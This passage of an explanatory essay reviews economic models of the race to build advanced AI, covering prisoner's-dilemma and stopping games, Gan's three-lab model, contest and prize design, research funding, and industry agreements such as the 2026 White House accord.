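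If this is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is smaller than *c*, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers normal development as long as the other chooses it too.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so the gain from accelerating alone is 20. One country's expected payoffs are then:

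| This country's choice | Rival's choice | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Normal | 70 | 50 |
| Normal | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

If the shared loss is 10, the country accelerates whatever its rival does. If the loss is 30, the country holds back when its rival does. But if the rival accelerates, the country is 20 better off accelerating too, whether the shared loss is 10, 30 or 1,000, because it suffers that loss either way.

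*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar cancellation in a model where competitors decide when to deploy AGI. Because a catastrophe would harm all of them, its size drops out of the condition for when they deploy, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't make them deploy later.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that may last many rounds, in which the countries earn something from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. Let *p* be the chance that a round passes without AGI. If each country picks one approach and keeps to it, normal development is stable when

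((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F,

where *C* is what a country earns per round if both develop normally, and *F* is what it earns if it alone accelerates. With the shared cost of 10, C has to exceed F by 10 if AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, but by only about 1.1 if the chance is one in ten. So countries find it easier to hold back when they think AGI is far away.

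Careful development has to earn a country more than accelerating would before AGI arrives, but a country that accelerates alone might well have better products to sell. The condition is easier to meet if countries can punish each other. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, and when AGI is distant enough, this threat is sufficient if both earn more when both are careful than when both accelerate. It works only if each can tell when the other has accelerated.

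### When would firms stop together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both and ask why such an agreement would be hard to reach.

In one model, two firms advance a dangerous technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profit at its rival's expense, but also risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Only advancing creates this risk, so once both firms have stopped, it disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

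In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's potential revenue grows at rate β as its own technology advances, and γ measures how strongly its share depends on being ahead. When the firms are level, a firm that advances alone increases its profit at the rate β + γ/2. If both advance, their shares don't change, and each firm's profit grows only at the rate β.

In the model, the hazard rate is λ₀ × eᵏᵗ, which starts at λ₀ and grows at rate *k*. The two firms together would do best to stop when the hazard reaches β. But each firm is willing to keep going until the hazard reaches β + γ/2, because it weighs the danger against the profit from getting ahead.

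Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with β at 0.3, γ at 1, λ₀ at 0.2 and k at 0.4. Reading their unit of time as a year, one can calculate the following:

| | Time until the last firm stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms together | 1.0 years | 22% |
| Earliest possible in equilibrium | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Latest possible in equilibrium | 3.5 years | 78% |

These results assume that each firm immediately sees when the other stops. A firm can therefore stop at the upper limit, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. But even with perfect information, the firms still go past the point they would both prefer.

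### Slow news and distrust

When one firm stops and its rival learns of it late, the firm that stopped falls behind while the rival keeps endangering both. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. If the delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they may go past the upper limit while waiting for each other.

Fudenberg and Koh study delay with an example so dangerous that both firms would do best to stop immediately. If they keep going, disaster strikes after one year on average. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay in the news is more than 15 years, so delay alone is a fairly weak obstacle to stopping in this example.

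Distrust is more serious. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the rival is "crazy" and will never stop whatever happens. Suppose news takes two years on average to arrive. In the same example, their formulas give these results:

| Chance each firm gives its rival of being willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
| 9% to 17% | Firms may both stop at once or may race forever |
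| Above 17% | Two rational firms may still race forever, but this becomes unlikely as trust rises |

At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. These thresholds are low because the example assumes a huge danger, which makes even a small chance of stopping it valuable. Firms need more trust when the danger is less extreme. If disaster took 20 months on average instead of 12, neither firm would ever stop unless each gave the other at least a 38% chance of being willing to stop.

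Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can also make cooperation harder, because a firm can keep going while it waits for proof. When each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, they can agree to stop together if news takes somewhat more than 2.3 years on average. If news is faster than that, each firm prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. If the delay falls below about seven months, it becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first and hope that its rival follows.

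The model depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. If the technology stays dangerous afterward, the speed at which the risk is growing deters a firm, rather than its current level. Fudenberg and Koh show that higher background risk can then prolong the race, because firms have less future profit to protect.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine?

Gan estimates how much competition speeds up AI research. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, while another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. The race begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

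At the end, each of the three labs has a business, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the three businesses together. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time. But a catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all three.

In one model, three racing labs each spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same share for all three, the share that maximised their combined payoff would be 0.06%, and they would finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

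The difference comes from how each lab values a month's delay. If all three wait together, nobody's odds of winning change. They lose only about 0.25% of the prize's value to discounting, so they will wait another month whenever that cuts the danger by at least 0.25%. (Here, danger means the hazard added up over the whole race.)

A lab that waits alone also loses some of its chance at the prize, so its total loss from a month's delay is 2.75% rather than 0.25%. Because the other two labs don't slow down, its delay removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all three would. So it will wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

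Gan estimates how much of the race is due to the prize and how much to the shared danger by removing each in turn. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, research would drop to 0.33% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 12%, which would close 91% of the gap in that chance between the race and the common rule. If instead each lab still competed for the prize but took full account of the danger that its own research creates for all of them, the chance would be 33%. Removing the competition for the prize after that would close only the remaining 39% of the gap.

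The answers differ because the effects of the two causes multiply. The prize accounts for 65% of the gap when averaged over both orders. That average drops to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, so which cause matters more depends on how dangerous the technology is.

### What would slow Gan's labs?

Gan also compares a common rule with weaker measures. The lengths in the second and third rows of the table below follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

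| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's share | 35% at its two rivals | 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Every lab must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
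| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one lab slows down alone, it achieves only about 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would, because its rivals slow down by less than it does. Spending more on safety makes research less dangerous, but the labs respond by racing faster and lose part of the benefit. In the model, the safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026 don't slow the race either, because the accord sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

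In theory, open publication works as well as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so speeding up wouldn't help it win. Each lab's research would also move all three labs forward, so each would take account of the full danger. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs can publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could use what they publish.

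Increasing the number of labs from two to four also shortens the race from 28 months to less than 15 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's figures describe a hypothetical scenario rather than the real AI industry. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how much a head start must matter for them to choose that split. The 18-month race is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a prediction, and Gan uses it to calculate how much slower the same labs would go under other arrangements.

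Some of the results still hold when the inputs change. If the race takes 36 months at full speed, the common rule stretches it to 84 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4%. But if the race takes less than about 13 months at full speed, or if racing carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, the labs don't choose to spend half their computing power on research at any value of the head start.

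The 12% limit is a concern because Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys ask about AI in general, and a full-speed race should be more dangerous. Still, someone who thinks a full-speed race carries only a 10% risk can't use this version of the model.

Delay helps in the model mainly because safety research accumulates over time. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, neither competition nor a common rule would lead them to slow research. The model leaves out patients who would have to wait longer for a cure and people outside the labs whom a catastrophe would kill. Its common rule is best for the labs, so the best timeline for society could be shorter or longer than 69 months.

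### How the models compare

These models give different answers partly because they measure different things:

| Model | Competitors | What they choose | Prize | What can be excessive | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI investment race* | AI companies | How much to invest, and when | A dominant share of revenue | Investment and debt | A few winners take most of the market |
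| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Teams | How much safety to give up | Being first with powerful AI | Danger | The slightest lead wins |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms | Speed or safety | Being first to AGI | Speed and danger | A rival's catastrophe harms everyone |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | Normal or accelerated development | First-mover advantage | Speed and danger | One country's haste endangers both |
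| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | When to stop | Profit from being ahead | How far the technology advances | Stopping ends the danger |
| Gan | Three labs | How much computing power to put into research | Commercial leadership | Speed and danger | Time makes AI safer |

Only the BIS model estimates whether total investment is too high. A race can be too fast without too much investment. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months under every arrangement. The common rule moves computing power from research to customers, so labs would own just as many chips with the rule as without it. Companies could also spend far too much on data centres for an AI system that endangered nobody.

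The models also give different answers on whether greater danger slows a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop earlier when the technology is more dangerous, because each can count on its rival to stop as well. The countries in the RAND game ignore the danger once they expect their rival to accelerate. This difference comes mostly from what competitors believe will happen if they hold back. Competitors who think the danger will remain anyway have little reason to slow down when warned about it.

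In several of the models, more competitors make AI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach that result by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while Gan gives each new lab its own computing power. Getting the same result from such different assumptions is some evidence for it. But both assume that a lab can work faster by taking less care over safety. If safer AI were also easier to sell, competition might not have this effect.

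None of the models directly tests whether researchers pick projects that will probably fail. In the RAND game, somebody is certain to build AGI. In Gan's model, all the labs reach the end unless a catastrophe stops them, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms advance steadily for as long as they choose. Each competitor may be unlikely to win the race, but its odds of technical success are either high or not modeled.

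In Gan's model, a lab can improve its chances only by doing more of the same research. A real lab could also try an unproven approach that might put it ahead of everyone else or produce nothing. The models of risky projects described earlier include that choice, but they are not calibrated to the AI industry.

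## What would reduce wasteful racing?

The right remedy depends on what is wrong with the race. Keeping some teams out helps if too many have entered, but can do harm if the problem is that teams are trying too few ideas. A smaller reward for the winner makes rivals spend less, which is good only if they were spending too much.

### Limiting the number of teams

A sponsor who offers a prize for the best solution can choose how many teams compete. Sponsors use research contests partly because a court can't easily judge how good an idea is or how hard a team worked on it, but can check whether the sponsor paid the prize. The economist Curtis Taylor (1995) modelled such contests in *Digging for Golden Carrots* and found that the sponsor should limit entry, because each team does less research when it has more rivals. Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*,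 showed that in a large class of contests the best number of finalists is two.

Suppose a sponsor wants teams to do 600 worth of research in total, and each team must also spend 20 on setup. A team's chance of winning equals its share of the research, as in a Tullock contest. With fewer finalists, the sponsor has to offer a larger prize, but it can recover the difference through entry fees.

| | 2 finalists | 4 finalists | 10 finalists |
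|---|---|---|---|
| Prize needed | 1,200 | 800 | 667 |
| Each finalist's expected profit before any fee | 280 | 30 | −13 |
| Total the sponsor can collect in fees | 560 | 120 | −133 (it has to pay them to enter) |
| Net cost to the sponsor | 640 | 680 | 800 |

The research costs 600 in every case, so each extra finalist adds only 20 in set-up costs. A single finalist would have no rival to push it to work. If the sponsor couldn't charge for places, two finalists would be the most expensive choice in the table.

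Two teams are also too few when nobody knows which approach will work. In the example, one team doing twice as much research is as good as two teams, but Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani found that extra competitors improved the results on highly uncertain problems.

The AI race has no sponsor who can set the size of the prize, pick the finalists or auction their places, because the prize comes mostly from customers and investors. But a government could charge teams to enter. In the earlier example, 496 teams entered a race that needed only 161. A fee of 2.97 per team would stop entry at 161 and raise 478, almost all of what the race would then be worth to society.

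But a government would have to know the prize, the odds and the value of the discovery to set the right fee. If the discovery is worth 2,000 to society instead of 1,000, the same fee still raises the net value of the race, from 994 to 1,281. At 4,000, the fee lowers the net value from 2,981 to 2,885, because the teams it keeps out would have added more than they cost. In AI, a high fee would also be hardest on neolabs, some of which are trying ideas that larger companies neglect.

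### Dividing the prize

Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela (2001) studied how a sponsor should divide a fixed sum of prize money in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*. In their model, contestants differ in ability and know only their own, and the sponsor wants to maximize total effort. A single prize is best if each extra unit of effort is no harder for a contestant than the last. If each extra unit is harder, several prizes can be better, because it is hard to get much more effort from the strongest contestants and a second prize encourages weaker ones.

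Rivals would put less effort into a wasteful race if they agreed beforehand to share part of the prize. If four equal rivals compete for a prize of 1,000 in a Tullock contest, they spend 750 in total. If they first agree to divide half of the prize equally, they compete only for the other 500 and spend 375 in total. Each rival's expected profit rises from 62.5 to 156.25.

However, sharing winnings among competitors doesn't reduce entry. In the entry example, the average return per team is the same no matter how the entrants divide their winnings, so 496 teams still enter. Sharing with the public, through a tax that takes half the winner's prize, would cut entry to 223 teams and raise the net value of the race from 1 to 448, counting the tax as a benefit to the public.

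The same tax could end a race that already had too few teams. When each attempt cost 8 and the discovery was worth 2,000 to society, a prize of 1,000 attracted 47 teams, about half the efficient number. If the tax halved the prize, even the first team would have to spend 8 for an expected return of only 5, so nobody would enter. Society would lose a race worth about 377.

Sharing the gains from AI could also make restraint easier. In the RAND game between two countries, the first to build AGI received 100 and the other received 20. With a shared cost of 10, each country accelerated no matter what its rival did. If the winner had to hand over more than 20 of its gain, each would be willing to develop normally as long as the other did. But the winner would have to keep that promise after winning, when it has the least reason to and may be the most powerful party. Some gains, such as fame and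 military power, also can't be redistributed through taxes.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can take part in the value AI creates. He doesn't propose a particular model or say how much OpenAI would give up. Without a binding commitment, a general hope that everyone will benefit gives rivals little reason to slow down.

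### Paying for neglected ideas

In the earlier example of two teams using the same standard approach, a team that switched to an unusual one would lose 22.5, while society would gain 105. A grant of 23 would therefore be enough to make the team switch. The funder wouldn't have to know which approach was best, only that the two were really different. Even that can be hard to judge, because researchers are good at describing ordinary projects as new.

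Competing for grants also takes up a lot of research time. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, report that a proposal typically takes 25 to 50 days to write. Since funders accept between 10% and 25% of proposals, applicants put in 100 to 500 days of work for each funded project. These figures rely mostly on researchers' own estimates of their time. In one private competition, 1,090 computer scientists applied for two awards worth $120,000 in total, so if each application cost $110 to prepare, the applicants together spent as much as the funder awarded.

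Reviewers may not choose the neglected ideas anyway. Schweiger and colleagues describe a study that found a bias at the European Research Council, a major public funder, against applicants with a history of high-risk research. Most of the bias arose at the first stage, when the panel saw only a short description of the project and the applicant's CV. Reviewers may be able to tell sound proposals from flawed ones, but they seem much worse at ranking the best. A funder might therefore lose little by choosing among the sound proposals by lottery, and applicants would have less reason to spend weeks polishing their applications.

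Publishing failures addresses a different cause of duplication. In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm hides a dead end to get a head start on the fallback project. Suppose that head start is worth $5 million and the rival will otherwise waste $20 million finding the same dead end. Both firms would be better off if the rival paid the first firm any amount between those two to disclose it. But a firm could collect the payment by reporting a good idea as a bad one, so the buyer would need to see the evidence. Public funders can require their grantees to publish failures, but they cannot require this of a private AI lab.

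### Funding that tolerates failure

Researchers don't need a winner-take-all prize to take risks. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by comparing two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds people rather than projects. In the 1990s, its appointments lasted five years, it was fairly forgiving at the first review, and scientists who lost funding got time to wind down. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, usually funded a specified project for a shorter period and was less forgiving if it failed.

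Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They gave more weight to the NIH-funded scientists whose earlier records resembled the HHMI group's, and measured how each group's work changed over time.

HHMI funding increased the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. One would expect both increases if the scientists were taking more risks. If HHMI had just picked scientists who were about to do better, there would be no obvious reason for them to have more flops.

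The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and HHMI may have seen promise that the earlier records didn't show. HHMI's support was generous, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra money. The scientists were also already among the best in their field. Schweiger and colleagues describe a Japanese study in which competitive funding was associated with more novel work among senior researchers but less novel work among junior ones.

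HHMI's scientists did not need to beat everyone else to keep their funding, and they seem to have taken more risks than scientists on ordinary grants. This kind of funding encourages long shots more directly than a huge prize, which also attracts extra entrants and makes them hurry. The main drawback is that the funder has to keep paying people for years without knowing whether they are working on a hard problem or getting nowhere. HHMI reduced that risk by choosing scientists with excellent records, which makes the method less useful for newcomers.

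### Joint projects and mergers

Rivals who join forces have no reason to duplicate each other's work or spend money just to finish first. In the Loury example, firms working jointly would each spend 49 instead of 121, and the discovery would take 3.6 years instead of 2.3. That would save 144 in total and, after allowing for the later discovery, raise the value of the research from 573 to 639.

That example assumes that the winner collects the whole value of the discovery. In a real market, a merger would also end the price competition that benefits customers, and Letina found that it can reduce the number of approaches tried. Hopenhayn and Squintani's single owner of an unsolved problem would avoid the crowding that competition causes, but nobody else would be left to correct the owner's mistakes.

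OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, argues for keeping rivals separate because competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power." Preventing that concentration is especially important if the prize is as large as AI developers expect. But companies could cooperate without merging, for example by sharing safety research and the results of dangerous-capability tests while still competing for customers.

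OpenAI's 2018 charter also commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

The promise was still on OpenAI's website on June 24, 2026, but it isn't in the principles that Altman published that April. Those contain a vaguer promise, in which OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

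The promise would be hard to apply to a close race. If three labs each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, all three might meet the typical trigger, and it wouldn't be clear who should assist whom. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and OpenAI would presumably have to decide whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. The promise also applies only near the end of the race, when most of the money would already have been spent. But that may be when haste is most dangerous, so the promise could still reduce the risk of an accident.

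### The White House accord

By September 2026, the heads of several AI companies were calling for broader action. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Altman also told Fortune that the industry had to put competition aside to deal with safety risks (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

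On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

Kanchwala reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, although President Trump called it "morally binding". It refers only vaguely to future laws. Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

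The companies therefore agreed to much less than some of their leaders had asked for. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Audits could still be useful, because they might catch careless work and because a later agreement on speed would need a way for outsiders to see what each company was doing.

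*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in October the leading companies were setting up a national structure to govern themselves. OpenAI's November document went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI wants labs to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike the accord, this would delay development if the safeguards were late. But it is only a proposal, and the same document calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

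### Why secret progress makes it harder to slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* examines when companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. Its two firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like, whereas firms in *Racing to Ruin*, the model described earlier, could only stop for good. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. If either firm's AI gets ahead of it, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits; otherwise there is no danger. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

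Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it develops at full speed, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks when its rival does. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. In the simplest version, the hazard rate is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. Firms that start level can keep pacing only if

λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth both firms would get if they raced. If the danger is smaller than that, a firm does better by racing. Racing remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g) × α, which is what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival doesn't. Between the two limits, the firms may both race or both pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

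Suppose α is 0.4 a year, β is 0.3 and *g* is one half. The limits are then 5% and 20% a year. At a hazard rate of 10%, both firms would be better off pacing, but if each expects the other to race, they will both race.

So far, each firm can see exactly what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag between developing a model internally and releasing it. The rival firm sees the model only when it is released, which is also when it starts to earn money and cause danger.

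The firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race as soon as it catches the other cheating. A longer detection lag weakens this threat because it gives the cheater a larger lead. With a lag of one year, a firm that secretly races is half a year of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are moving at top speed. With these numbers, the cheater's profit remains about 16% higher than if the two had raced with neither ahead.

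The next table applies their formula to the same example, with a discount rate of 20% a year.

| Hazard rate when AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | They can't at any lag |
| 6% | 5 months |
| 8% | 16 months |
| 10% | 2.4 years |
| 15% | 5.9 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make slowing down worthwhile. Secrecy may be a bigger problem in practice than in the model, because a company can use a secret AI system to speed up its own research, and its lead could then keep growing after its rival found out.

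Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Anthropic announced a similar arrangement with METR in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. Both companies can redact some information, and OpenAI can also ask to delay publication. If the redactions hide how capable the newest models are, or the delays are long, rivals will still learn about a company's progress too late.

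Faster safety research would also help in the model. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the limits would drop to 2.5% and 10%, so racing forever would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard rate of 15%. Governments could fund safety research that every lab can use. In Gan's model, however, labs respond to more safety research by racing faster, because it makes speed less dangerous and, unlike the labs in the other model, they can't agree to advance only as fast as safety does.

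### What slowing down would cost

Slowing a race also delays its benefits. OpenAI's reasons to keep building more capable AI include faster scientific discovery, new treatments for disease and better defence against cyberattacks. If AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, as Amodei hopes, some people would die because of a delay.

Whether a delay is worth it depends on how much danger it removes. Suppose a four-year delay costs 8% of AI's total value, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. If the delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, society can expect to keep 86% of the value instead of 25%. If it cuts the chance from 10% to 5%, society can expect to keep 87% instead of 90%, so the delay isn't worth it. People who agree about how a race works can therefore disagree about slowing it if they disagree about the danger.

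Slowing down may also protect the companies that are already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have warned that government intervention could do this. An agreement among the companies has a similar problem, since rivals who agree to develop new products more slowly can look like a cartel. Requiring a set level of safety before each step would be easier to defend than fixing each company's market share, although large companies would still meet the requirement more easily than small ones.

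Rivals outside an agreement may keep racing. Suppose four companies compete for a prize of 1,000 in a Tullock contest, and three agree to halve their spending.

| | No agreement | Three companies halve their spending |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by each of the three | 187.5 | 93.75 |
| Spending by the fourth | 187.5 | 249 |
| Total spending | 750 | 530 |
| Winning odds of the fourth | 25% | 47% |
| Expected profit of each of the three | 62.5 | 83 |
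| Expected profit of the fourth | 62.5 | 221 |

The agreement still reduces total spending, because the outsider's extra spending cancels only about a fifth of the members' cut. The three members earn more than before, but the outsider earns the most, so each company would rather stay out while the others sign. If the outsider is also the least careful, the agreement could make a disaster more likely even though total spending falls.

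Chinese developers are the most obvious outsiders, since none of them signed the White House accord. Their best open-weight models are some months behind the leading American ones, which gives American companies some room to slow down before losing the lead. If those companies slowed down, followers who learn by copying would also have less to copy. But a delay of several years would be much longer than that lead, so it would probably need China's agreement and a way to verify that both sides complied. A neolab that found a much more efficient method would be even harder to include, because others might not realize it needed to be part of the agreement until it had caught up.
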